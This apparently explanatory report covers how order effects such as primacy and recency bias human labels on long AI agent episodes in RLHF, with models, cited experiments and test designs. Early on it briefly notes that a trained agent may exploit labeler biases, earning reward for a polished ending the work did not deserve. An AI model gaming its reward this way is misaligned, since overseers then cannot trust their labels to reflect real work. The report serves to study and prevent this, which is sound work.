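# Labeling protocols that counter order effects when people judge long agent episodes

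## How order effects enter labels on long episodes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. A person judging a chatbot reads a few paragraphs, but a person judging an agent that searches the web or edits a codebase has to turn dozens of steps into one verdict. That verdict can depend on the order of the steps. If labelers give extra weight to how a run began or ended, the training data reflects that weighting, and the trained agent may too.

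An *episode*, also called a trajectory or a run, is the complete record of one attempt by an agent at a task. A *segment* is a contiguous part of an episode that a labeler sees or scores as a unit. The *overall label* is the labeler's single rating of an episode or choice between two episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons of trajectories and numerical ratings among the standard kinds of feedback, along with rankings, corrections and comments in natural language.

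Developers use the overall labels to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that assigns a number to an agent's behavior, and then train the agent to get high numbers from it. A modest set of labeled episodes can then guide training on many unlabeled ones, but a flaw in the labels also affects training well beyond the episodes that people judged. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the possibility that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgment as one of the disputed risks of RLHF. If labelers overrate endings, a polished closing message could earn reward that the work before it did not deserve.

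### A formula that counts every step equally

The link between labels and rewards is the *preference model*: the formula that turns the rewards within two episodes into the probability that a labeler prefers one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It uses the *partial return* of each episode, meaning the unweighted sum of the rewards in it:

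$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r^A_t\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t r^A_t\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t r^B_t\right)}$$

Here $r^A_t$ is the reward that the reward model assigns to step $t$ of episode A. The probability that the labeler prefers A is 50% if the two episodes' rewards have equal sums, 73% if A's sum is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

This formula describes a labeler without order effects, because it doesn't include the position of each step. Adding a tenth of a point to the reward at step 3 changes the probability by exactly as much as adding it at step 70, and shuffling the rewards within an episode doesn't change the probability.

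Suppose real labelers give more weight to how a run ends. Run A starts well and ends badly, run B starts badly and ends well, and the two are equally good by the developers' standard. The formula gives an even split, but labelers pick B 70% of the time. To match their choices, training has to make B's sum of rewards higher than A's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula has no way to account for position, so training raises the reward for whatever tends to happen late in the runs labelers liked, such as a passing test or a tidy summary, and lowers it for what tends to happen early. Careful checking in the first ten steps may end up with too little reward just because it came first.

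If episodes A and B contain exactly the same steps in a different order, a reward model that scores each step in isolation gives them equal total rewards, so it can't fit labels that rank one above the other. A reward model that scores each step using the earlier steps as context can fit those labels. Some reward models instead give the whole episode a single score, and that score directly reflects how labelers weighted the steps.

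### Order effects, and where they arise

An *order effect* is a change in a judgment caused by the order in which a person sees the same information. *Primacy* is extra weight on what the person saw first, and *recency* is extra weight on what they saw last. An ideal reasoner would show neither, because they would follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The theorem multiplies the current odds by one factor for each independent piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication does not change the result.

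People's final estimates often depend on the order in which they see the evidence. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants watched beads come out of a hidden box and estimated the probability that it was a particular box. Some sequences were mirror images of each other, with the same eight beads, but the stronger evidence came first in one and last in the other. Final estimates were higher when the stronger evidence came last, and the difference was larger for more lopsided sequences. The proposed explanation is that people underweight what they already believed each time a new bead arrives. This discount compounds, so if every new item reduced the weight of everything before it by a tenth, the first of eight items would count for slightly less than half as much as the eighth.

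Order effects do not always favor recent evidence, though. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that the existence of order effects is largely established but their direction is unsettled. It notes that many researchers tie primacy to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for a view already held. In research closer to AI, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a finding by Schreiner and colleagues that people evaluating a sequence often put disproportionate weight on the most recent outcome, although that task still differs from labeling an agent's log.

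In a labeling project, order can matter at three levels:

- Within an episode, the labeler may weight early and late steps differently.
- Between the two members of a pair, the labeler may favor an episode because it came first or second.
- Across a labeling session, a mediocre run may look good after five terrible ones, and the labeler's standards may drift with fatigue.

From here on, this report focuses on order within an episode. It covers the order of items in a pair or a session only where a remedy affects it, because countering one order effect can easily alter another.

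### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn gave the best-known formal account in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model a person holds a current belief, meets a piece of evidence, and moves the belief part of the way:

$$S_k=S_{k-1}+w_k\,[s(x_k)-R]$$

$S_k$ is a person's belief after $k$ pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a labeler, it could be how strongly they believe the agent did the task well. The term $s(x_k)$ is how strong the $k$-th piece seems to the person, $R$ is the reference point they compare it with, and $w_k$ sets the size of the adjustment.

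In what Hogarth and Einhorn call evaluation mode, the person takes each piece as counting for or against the hypothesis. Strength then runs from −1 to +1, $R$ is 0, and the adjustment weight depends on the current belief:

$$w_k=\begin{cases}\alpha\,S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k)\le R\\ \beta\,(1-S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k)>R\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively, with 1 meaning full sensitivity. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the rule as a contrast or surprise effect, where a higher current belief falls more after bad news and rises less after good news.

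For example, a labeler might start at 0.5, be fully sensitive to both good and bad evidence, and see one good segment (+0.6) and one equally bad one (−0.6).

| Order | Start | After the first segment | After the second segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Bad, then good | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

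The labeler's belief ends at 0.68 if the bad segment comes first and at 0.32 if it comes second. The bad segment lowers the belief by 0.30 in the first case and by 0.48 in the second, because the good segment has already raised the belief and a higher belief falls further. If the segments were instead scored with rewards of +0.6 and −0.6, the partial return would be zero in either order.

For one good item of strength $a$ and one bad item of strength $b$, with full sensitivity, the gap between the two orders is $a \times b$, whatever the starting belief. (Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.) The order effect is therefore larger when the items are stronger. If all the evidence points the same way, the gap vanishes, because each good item multiplies the remaining doubt, $1-S$, by a fixed factor. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies that prediction to auditors,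 who collect evidence piece by piece, much as labelers do. The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) support the prediction for mixed evidence. They found a recency effect that was larger when the conflicting items lay further apart in value and remained significant even among participants who had received training.

An agent's run usually contains mixed evidence, and the order effect grows with the number of segments. If the same labeler sees nine mildly good segments (+0.3 each) and one bad one (−0.6), the equation gives a final belief of 0.97 when the bad segment comes first and 0.39 when it comes last. These values assume full sensitivity, and nobody has measured a shift that large in people labeling agent episodes.

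Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, ran an experiment similar to the two-item example. Participants judged whether a set of five sticks was longer or shorter than five inches on average. Two contestants each showed the participant one stick. One contestant would win money if the verdict was "longer", the other if it was "shorter". When the two sticks were equally strong evidence in opposite directions, participants leaned toward the verdict supported by the stick they saw second, although weighting both evenly would have left them undecided.

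The model can also produce primacy if the labeler's sensitivity falls as the sequence goes on. If sensitivity to the second segment is halved, as might happen with a tired or bored reader, good-then-bad ends at 0.56 and bad-then-good at 0.44, so the order with the good start ends higher. Recency gives way to primacy when sensitivity to the second segment drops below 62.5% of full. Predicting whether a particular group of labelers will favor beginnings or endings therefore requires data on those labelers, not just the equation.

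In the model, people encode evidence in either evaluation mode or estimation mode. In estimation mode, the person treats each item as a reading of some quantity, and $R$ becomes the previous belief $S_{k-1}$. Each item then pulls the belief toward its own value, which makes the belief a running average. If the adjustment weight stayed at 0.3 over ten segments, the tenth segment would have a weight of 0.3 in the final figure and the first would have a weight of about 0.01.

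Hogarth and Einhorn further distinguish two response modes. In the *step-by-step* mode the person states a belief after each item, and the equation applies as written. In the *end-of-sequence* mode the person answers once, after seeing everything, and makes a single adjustment from the starting belief:

$$S_k=S_0+w_k\,[s(x_1,\dots,x_k)-R]$$

The labeler now forms one aggregate impression of the whole series. If that impression is a plain sum, +0.6 and −0.6 cancel and the labeler stays at 0.5 in either order. But if the labeler remembers the opening or the ending better, the impression again depends on order.

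An overall label is an end-of-sequence response, but a labeler may well form an opinion partway through a long log and keep adjusting it before giving the label. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* raises a similar possibility for a different task, in which people made a series of risky choices about inflating a balloon. It acknowledges that participants may have used both step-by-step and end-of-sequence processing, or switched between them, and it treats the task's complexity and length as factors in the order effect.

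Setting $R$ to zero is also a simplification. Barnett and colleagues fitted models to each participant's first judgment and scored them on a criterion where lower is better. A model with a neutral reference point scored 57.7, while one that left $R$ free scored −13.3. With $R$ above zero, weak evidence in favor can fall short of the reference point and lower the belief. A labeler who expects competent work might likewise mark an agent down for a small success. Barnett and colleagues' preferred model, in which the judge reasons about why a contestant chose to show a particular stick, scored −16.4, which is hardly distinguishable from −13.3 given standard errors of around nine.

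According to the *peak-end rule*, people's rating of a past experience follows the average of its most intense moment and its final moment, and duration has little effect. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, however, a model that averaged all the events did better than a peak-end model.

### How much a labeler has to read

Agent episodes are too long to hold in memory the way a person can hold two sticks or eight beads. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by search agents, which answer hard questions by repeatedly querying the web and reading pages. The runs average 73.1 messages and 65.1K tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token, that is about 49,000 words, or more than three hours of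 reading at 250 words a minute. Most of that text came from the search tools, which returned 49.1K of the tokens, while the agent's reasoning took up 15.3K.

The average length of a failed run ranges from 24K tokens for one agent to 118.3K for another. Other collections of failed agent runs are shorter, though they are measured in different units. Liang and colleagues report averages of 22.2 messages for one general-purpose set and 51.7 steps for a set of coding runs. Their own runs are all failures by open-weight models, so their lengths should not be taken as typical of successful runs or of agents in general.

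The annotators in this study marked the critical error in each run, the earliest decision that established the failure. They did not give overall labels, so their work does not measure an order effect. Of the critical errors, 45.9% lay in the final third of the run, where an even spread would put 33%, so some extra attention to the ending is justified and is not necessarily a sign of bias. But the agents made a further 16.7 tool calls on average after the critical error, and Liang and colleagues observe that automated auditors reading the record in a single pass tend to settle on too late a step, because a failure is far more visible in its later symptoms than at its source. The human annotators, four researchers who each had over a year's experience of language-model agents, did not start from the log alone, because a language model first proposed likely error regions for them to confirm,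 correct or reject.

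## Checking whether your labels have an order effect

Moving a mistake from step 5 to step 60 usually changes the episode itself, so a harsher verdict on the second version doesn't establish an order effect. An agent that misreads a file at step 5 either builds on the misreading for the rest of the run or notices it and recovers. At step 60, the misreading can spoil less work, but the agent also has less time to fix it. If the verdicts differ, labelers may have judged both runs correctly.

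### When the end of a run deserves more weight

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. In the failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent wrote an entire website in the wrong folder, and nothing looked wrong until it tried to save the work at step 23. If the command had failed at step 22 instead, far less work would have ended up in the wrong folder.

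An early error that the agent fixed should also count for less than the same error left unfixed at the end. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, and a successful recovery took a median of five steps. Errors near the end are the most likely to remain unfixed, so labelers who penalize late errors more heavily may be responding to whether the errors were fixed rather than to when they occurred.

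The state a run ends in is another good reason to care about its ending. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is about to hit a brick wall. In the other, it has just escaped the wall with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so partial return favors the first, but Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the second.

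Knox and colleagues tested this idea with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. It also loses 1 for each move on an ordinary road. Participants learned the payoffs, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of the 143 participants, they excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension survey and 35 more who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

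Their alternative to partial return is *regret*, which measures how much of the available reward a segment threw away. In a game without chance events, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the most reward the van could still collect from there. In the regret model, people tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

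For example, suppose one van drives along a plain road from six moves away to three moves away, and another drives the same stretch in the opposite direction. Both segments have a partial return of −3. But the best possible total from six moves away is 45 (five moves at −1, then the 50), and from three moves away it is 48. The approaching segment therefore has a regret of 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0, and the retreating segment has a regret of 48 − (−3 + 45) = 6. The two segments contain the same places in opposite orders, and it's reasonable to prefer the one that ends nearer the goal. *SP3O* (2026), which adds an estimate of the end state's value to its preference model, gives a similar example of an evaluator who prefers movement toward a goal even when the average distance is the same.

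The participants' choices were consistent with this. Knox and colleagues found that, among pairs whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount, preferences still correlated with the change in the state's value from start to end (Spearman correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). Regret also predicted choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 versus 0.62 (lower is better, and a 50/50 prediction scores 0.69).

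When they fitted separate weights to the start value, the partial return and the end value, the loss fell to 0.55. The weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, so a point of value in the final position counted almost as much as a point earned along the way. For the two vans above, those weights predict that about 82% of people would choose the approaching one.

These people knew the exact payoffs and watched only three moves, and Knox and colleagues chose many of the pairs because the two models disagreed about them. So the weights shouldn't be applied to someone reading a 150-step log. But the result shows that a preference for good endings is not always a bias.

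This justification is weaker for complete episodes. Knox and colleagues note that regret and partial return give the same preference probabilities when two segments start in the same state, both end in terminal states (where no more reward is possible) and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labels on whole trajectories by comparing sums of rewards, but avoids that rule for short segments because it matches human judgments poorly there.

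A finished agent run is roughly such a case, as long as the reward at the last step includes the value of what the agent leaves behind, such as working code. A labeler can then give the result a lot of weight without showing an order effect. The bias is any extra weight the labeler gives the ending when two runs have the same result, lasting damage and repairs. A run that stops at a step limit is harder to treat this way, because someone may still continue the unfinished work.

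The order effect also depends on what the labelers were asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed which preference model people's choices fit by showing them the underlying quantities, training them, or rewording the question, although rewording had significant effects only in some settings. Asking "Which result is better?" encourages labelers to give the ending more weight than asking "Which agent worked better?" does. Developers should therefore decide beforehand whether they want labelers to judge the result or the agent's work, and a pilot test should use the same question, instructions and training as the real labeling.

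### Planting the same defect early, midway or late

One way around the main difficulty is to use a defect that does the same damage wherever it occurs. Two examples are insulting the user in a progress message and opening a private file that the agent has no reason to read and never uses. A bad code edit would not work, because later steps may depend on it.

1. Choose about 40 real episodes of middling quality, so that verdicts have room to move in either direction.
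2. Make three copies of each and insert the defect about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through. Leave everything else unchanged, including the final result.
3. Show the copies side by side to reviewers who know about the experiment. Drop any episode in which they think the defect does more harm in one position than another.
4. Give each labeler only one copy of each episode, and rotate the copies so that each labeler sees the three positions about equally often.
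5. Collect the usual overall label. Only then ask whether the labeler noticed the defect.
6. Compare the share of failure verdicts across the three positions.

The test includes a copy with the defect midway because primacy and recency can occur together. If labelers give extra weight to both the start and end of an episode, they may judge the early and late copies equally harshly, and comparing only those two would suggest no order effect. Milder verdicts on the midway copies would reveal it.

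This test separates position from content better than the other two, because the defect and the rest of the run are identical in all three copies. The question in step 5 helps explain why labelers might fail fewer runs when the defect comes midway. If they also report seeing the defect less often, they probably skimmed the middle. If they report it just as often, they gave it less weight, and a fix for skimming may not help.

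This check can't rule out every sensible reason for a difference. A labeler might think an agent has improved if it insults the user at the start and then behaves well for an hour, but that it's getting worse if the insult comes late. The reviewers in step 3 may catch some of these cases, but they could share the labelers' intuition. One remedy is to ask a few labelers afterwards to explain their verdicts.

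The result also applies only to defects that can be moved safely, and many of the most important errors can't be. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the most common cause of the decisive error (30.7%) was a false premise, where the agent acted on an unchecked assumption. Its later reasoning built on that assumption, so moving the error would mean rewriting the rest of the run.

### How many labels the planted defect needs

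Suppose labelers fail 30% of the runs when the defect comes early and 45% when it comes late. A standard approximation for the number of labels in each arm (each position of the defect) is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.30(0.70)+0.45(0.55)]}{(0.45-0.30)^2}\approx 160$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a true difference of this size four times out of five. The brackets contain the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict in each arm.

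Three arms need 480 labels, four for each of the 120 copies. Twelve labelers would supply them by reading 40 episodes each. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per run. At that pace, 480 labels would take 240 to 320 hours. Those annotators were looking for the origin of a failure in very long logs, so an overall label might be quicker.

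Smaller effects take many more labels to detect. A rise half as large, from 30% to 37.5%, takes about 620 labels per arm. A pilot with 30 labels per arm would miss most order effects of a realistic size, so a null result from it would be very weak evidence that there is no order effect.

The formula treats every label as independent, but two labels from the same strict labeler or on the same episode are not. Rotating the copies corrects for much of this, because each labeler and each episode contributes to all three arms. The analysis should still use a logistic regression with separate terms for labelers and episodes. Adding episodes is also better than collecting more labels on a few, since the effect of moving a defect may vary between episodes.

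### Comparing episodes that mirror each other

A mirrored pair is an improving episode and a declining one with the same segment scores in reverse order. If people who see only single segments score one episode's segments 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the other's should score 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2. Both episodes total 27, so labelers with no order effect should split evenly between them. Recency favors the improving episode, and primacy favors the declining one.

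The cleanest material comes from runs made up of unrelated tasks, such as an agent answering five separate support tickets.

1. Have one group of people score each ticket on its own.
2. Build two sets of tickets, X and Y, with matching scores.
3. Show half of the labelers X in improving order against Y in declining order. Show the other half X declining against Y improving.
4. Vary which episode of the pair appears first on the screen.
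5. Count how often labelers choose the improving episode.

Because step 3 swaps the orders, a hidden difference in quality between X and Y favors the improving episode in half of the data and the declining episode in the other half. Using two sets also keeps labelers from seeing the same tickets twice, which would reveal the experiment to them.

If labelers choose the improving episode 60% of the time, about 195 choices are enough to distinguish that rate from 50% with the same power and significance level as before. If they choose it 70% of the time, about 47 are enough. Each choice requires reading two episodes, so 195 choices require 390 readings.

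The mirrored test is much harder to interpret for ordinary agent runs, where each step builds on the last. An improving run generally ends nearer to its goal than a declining one, so labelers who prefer it may be right. Matching the two runs on their final result removes part of this problem, but it leaves an odd selection of runs, because a run that goes steadily downhill and still succeeds is unusual. With unrelated tickets, the agent produces the same amount of good and bad work in either order, so a preference for one order is much better evidence of bias.

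Mirroring can also miss an order effect. If labelers give equal extra weight to the first and last segments, both members of the pair gain the same amount and the choices split evenly. Adding pairs with scores like 5, 2, 2, 5 and 2, 5, 5, 2 makes this effect detectable. Both sequences have the same sum, so a preference for the first means that labelers give the ends more weight than the middle.

### Estimating position weights from segment scores

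A team that already has a few hundred overall labels can look for an order effect without building any artificial episodes. The method is to divide each episode into, say, five equal segments, have other people score the segments, and use regression to find out how much each segment contributed to the overall label:

$$y_i=b+\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\,q_{ik}+c\,o_i+\varepsilon_i$$

For episode $i$, $y_i$ is the overall rating, $q_{ik}$ is the average score of segment $k$, and $o_i$ records whether the final result passed an independent check. Each $w_k$ is a position weight, $c$ is the weight on the result, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. If all five position weights are equal, there is no sign of an order effect. For pass-or-fail labels, the equivalent model is a logistic regression.

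The procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of labeled episodes, including successes and failures.
2. Give the segments in shuffled order to people who haven't seen the overall labels, with just enough context to follow each one.
3. Get at least two scores per segment.
4. Fit the regression and test whether the five weights are equal.

The segment scores have to come from people who didn't rate the whole episode. If the same person does both, their overall impression can influence their segment scores, and whichever segment shaped that impression most will seem to carry extra weight.

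This is the only one of the three tests that uses the actual labels on the actual runs, so its result is the most relevant to training, but it is also the weakest at identifying causes. If an agent makes an early error and later repairs it, the person scoring the early segment marks it down without knowing about the repair, while the overall labeler rightly forgives the error. The regression then gives early segments a low weight that looks like recency. Adding a variable for repaired errors helps, as does including the result $o_i$. Without $o_i$, the regression attributes the outcome's influence on the overall label to the last segment.

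Knox and colleagues could estimate the weights of start and end values because they had designed the game and could calculate every $V(s)$. No such calculation exists for an agent in a codebase. A rough substitute is to show someone only the final state of the files and ask how much work remains.

Unequal noise can also produce a false order effect. Random error in a segment's scores shrinks its estimated weight. When segment qualities don't correlate with each other, the estimate equals the true weight times the reliability of the scores (the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality). If the true weights are equal, but the last segment's scores have a reliability of 0.8 because failures are obvious by then and the first segment's have a reliability of 0.5, the last segment will seem to count 60% more. Averaging three scorers instead of one would raise a reliability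 of 0.5 to 0.75, so it makes sense to collect more scores for the segments that people find hard to judge.

An agent that works well early usually works well late, and this correlation between segments makes their weights harder to tell apart. If every pair of segments correlates at 0.5, estimating the difference between two weights takes twice as many episodes as it would with no correlation. Even 200 episodes, with five segments and two scorers, require 2,000 segment scores. If the weights turn out to be unequal, developers should first rule out repairs and unequal noise as the explanation. They can then fit unequal weights as part of reward learning.

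### Why disagreement is not evidence of an order effect

Checking how often labelers agree is not a substitute for these tests, though people reading long agent logs do disagree a lot. For LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students look for the root cause in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. They defined the root cause as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error left unrepaired at the end of the run. In the main round, 294 of the runs had more than one annotator, which gave 310 pairs of annotations. An earlier calibration round on 100 runs gave another 296 pairs.

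| Distance between the two chosen steps | Calibration round | Main round |
|---|---|---|
| Same step | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 46.6% | 38.1% |

Even in the main round, fewer than half of the annotator pairs agreed on the exact step, and almost as many were more than 20 steps apart. The runs often involved several agents with different roles, and much of the gap came from disagreement about which one was at fault. The median distance was zero steps when two annotators blamed the same role and 42 when they blamed different roles.

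None of this shows an order effect, because an order effect would push many labelers in the same direction, and disagreement only measures how far apart they are. If everyone on a team ignored the first half of every run, they could agree on nearly every label and still have a large recency effect. Labelers who weigh all the steps evenly would still often disagree if half of them thought skipping a test was serious and the other half thought it was trivial, even though there would be no order effect.

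The distances in the table also don't show whether people tend to pick too late a step. If one annotator picks step 30 and another picks step 80, either could be wrong. A planted defect would help here too, because its true position is known and each error can be counted as early or late. Even then, picking the wrong step doesn't mean the overall label is wrong, because two annotators can disagree about where a run went wrong and still agree that it failed.

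*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gives an example that looks closer to an order effect. Fifty people gave feedback on agents playing three simple games, and nearly identical moments at least 100 timesteps apart in the same run received very different feedback. The moments differed in position, but this is evidence only of inconsistency unless the later ones received consistently higher or consistently lower feedback.

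High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out an order effect either. Zhao and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, of between 0.78 and 0.94 for their main annotations. Their two annotators checked every run independently, but both started from the same draft, written by a language model. If the draft placed errors too late in a run, both annotators could keep the mistake and agree on it. The shared draft may not be the main reason agreement was higher than in LongRCA Bench, though, because the runs were also much shorter.

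Label noise increases the number of labels a pilot needs. Suppose careful readers would fail 30% of runs with an early defect and 45% of runs with a late one, but a fifth of the labels are effectively coin flips. The observed failure rates become 34% and 46%, and the number of labels needed in each arm rises from about 160 to about 260.

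## Cutting the episode into segments

A labeler who reads a whole run and gives one verdict weighs its parts mentally. Cutting the run into segments lets the developers do most of that weighting with a formula they fixed beforehand. People score one segment at a time, and the developers use the formula to combine the scores, so a strong ending can't count for more than the formula allows.

1. Decide how to divide the runs before looking at any results. A boundary can fall after a fixed number of steps, at the end of a subtask, or at a change of state, such as the moment a test suite starts passing.
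2. Write down the rule for combining the scores, such as taking their mean.
3. Show the labeler the task, a short factual note on how things stand, and one segment.
4. Ask for a score for that segment alone.
5. Clear the segment from the screen before showing the next one, and don't let the labeler change earlier scores.
6. Calculate the overall label from the segment scores instead of asking the labeler for it.

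Labelers still remember earlier segments after step 5 clears the screen, so an impressive second segment may raise the score of the third. This effect of one segment on the next score is called *carryover*. Giving every segment to a different person prevents it, but then each person has to learn the context. Presenting the segments in different orders is a way to deal with carryover that takes less work, and the next section covers it along with experiments on rating school lessons.

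### Why shorter segments leave less room for an order effect

Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, give the example of a spectator whose enjoyment of a play rises through the values 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Suppose the spectator's overall rating is the average of the sequence's mean and its final value. The mean is 6.5 and the final value is 9, so the rating is 7.75. If the same values come in falling order, the mean is still 6.5 but the final value is 4, so the rating drops to 5.25.

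If the episode is divided into three segments, the first segment of the rising version contains 4 and 5. Its mean is 4.5 and its final value is 5, so its rating, the average of the two, is 4.75. The other two segments get 6.75 and 8.75. If the rater's overall rating is the mean of the three segment ratings, the rising version gets 6.75 and the falling version gets 6.25.

| Division of the six values | Rising order | Falling order | Gap |
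|---|---|---|---|
| One whole | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Three parts of two | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six parts of one | 6.50 | 6.50 | 0 |

For a steady rise or fall of one point per step, the gap is $(m-1)/2$, where $m$ is the number of steps in each segment. The gap therefore depends on how long the segments are, not on how many there are.

This arithmetic assumes that people remember how good each act was but forget its shape, and that they then give the acts equal weight. If the spectator instead applied the mean-and-end rule again, to the ratings of the three acts, the rising play would get 7.75 and the falling one 5.25, restoring the whole gap of 2.5. This is why the overall label in step 6 should come from a formula that takes the mean, which gives the segments equal weight, rather than from the labeler.

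Some evidence suggests that people weight separate experiences more evenly than the parts of a single one. In one experiment in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely used mechanical pressure to give participants 42 patterns of pain in about an hour. Their rating of each pattern depended on how its intensity changed, especially towards the end, but their rating of the whole session followed the mean intensity. Ariely and Zauberman treat that result only as a starting point, because the experiment had little statistical power to answer the question.

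### Breaks in annoying sounds and stock charts

Their first experiment tested the idea directly. Fifty-four students at Duke University listened to an unpleasant noise, similar to an emergency broadcast signal, that changed in loudness every five seconds. The loudness followed four patterns, each with the same total amount of noise: rising, falling, falling then rising, and rising then falling. Each student heard every pattern twice, once without interruption and once with five-second silences between the parts, and rated the overall annoyance of each trial from 0 to 100.

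Half of the design concerned running ratings, which people give while still watching or listening. One group of students gave only an overall rating at the end of each trial. The other group also moved a marker on the screen throughout the trial to show how annoying the noise was at each moment.

| Condition | Patterns with a rising end | Patterns with a falling end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
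| Breaks | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |
| Overall rating only | 79.6 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
| Running ratings as well | 76.2 | 57.7 | 18.5 |

Breaks cut the gap roughly in half, and running ratings cut it by a third. Breaks pulled the annoyance ratings of the different noise patterns closer together, but the average over all patterns was about 66 with or without them.

The evidence is stronger for breaks than for running ratings. Every student heard both the broken and the unbroken sounds, and breaks significantly changed the influence of the pattern (F(3,156) = 16.63, p < 0.001). The test of running ratings compared two groups of students. Running ratings also significantly changed the influence of the pattern (F(3,156) = 5.08, p < 0.002), but the separate comparisons for rising and falling ends were weaker. Their reported p-values of 0.046 and 0.024 match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests on the same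 F values would give about 0.09 and 0.05.

Ariely and Zauberman suspect that the two treatments work the same way. Someone who moves the marker to "low", then "medium", then "high" may come to see the noise as three episodes instead of one. The similar results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because people who track every moment might simply remember the early ones better.

The second experiment used 120 students at Duke and the University of North Carolina, and a task closer to judging performance. The students answered questions about their investment preferences, then watched four portfolios of five stocks each, which they believed a computer had chosen to suit them. They rated how satisfied they were with their performance as investors. A bar chart showed the value of each stock changing over time. The bars moved smoothly for some students and in five distinct steps for others.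 Both versions lasted equally long, which removes a weakness of the first experiment, where the silences had lengthened the trials.

The difference in satisfaction between rising and falling portfolios was again smaller when the bars moved in steps (F(1,117) = 25.42, p < 0.001) and when students gave running ratings (F(1,117) = 28.89, p < 0.001). The results were similar for the patterns that changed direction halfway (F(1,117) = 14.04 for steps and 9.29 for running ratings). The two treatments did not interact significantly, so neither seemed to make the other redundant.

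The difference was also larger between the plain rising and falling portfolios than between the two that changed direction. Those two differ in how they begin and end, so Ariely and Zauberman conclude that the opening also affects the overall rating and that a rule based only on the peak and the end is too simple.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a more accurate judgment, though. Preferring a rising portfolio is partly sensible, because an investor whose portfolio ends high has more money than one whose portfolio ends low. The same is true of preferring an agent run that ends with working code. Breaks may reduce both the justified and the unjustified weight people give to a good final state, which is an argument for scoring the result separately.

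Participants in both experiments also gave one overall rating per trial and did not score the parts separately. The experiments show that breaks alone weaken the influence of the pattern, though about half of it remained in the sounds experiment. Using a formula to calculate the label from separate scores should remove more, but this is an inference from the arithmetic that neither experiment tested.

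### Where to put the boundaries

The position of breaks matters as well as their number. *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports four further experiments in which more partitions again led people to weight the parts more equally. Breaks at a local high or low point also changed people's overall evaluations and their predictions of what would come next. Ariely and Zauberman conclude that people judge the components of a sequence much as they judge whole sequences, so a labeler who overweights the end of a run will probably overweight the end of a segment too.

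Under the mean-and-end rule, moving a segment boundary by one step could substantially change the score for the same work. Suppose six steps are worth 7, 7, 1, 7, 7 and 7, where the 1 is a bad mistake. The true mean is 6. If the boundary comes right after the mistake, the first segment ends on its worst step and gets a 3, the second gets a 7, and the whole run gets a 5. If the boundary comes just before the mistake, the second segment starts with the mistake but ends on good steps. The segments then get 7 and 6.25, and the run gets 6.5 after weighting the segments by length.

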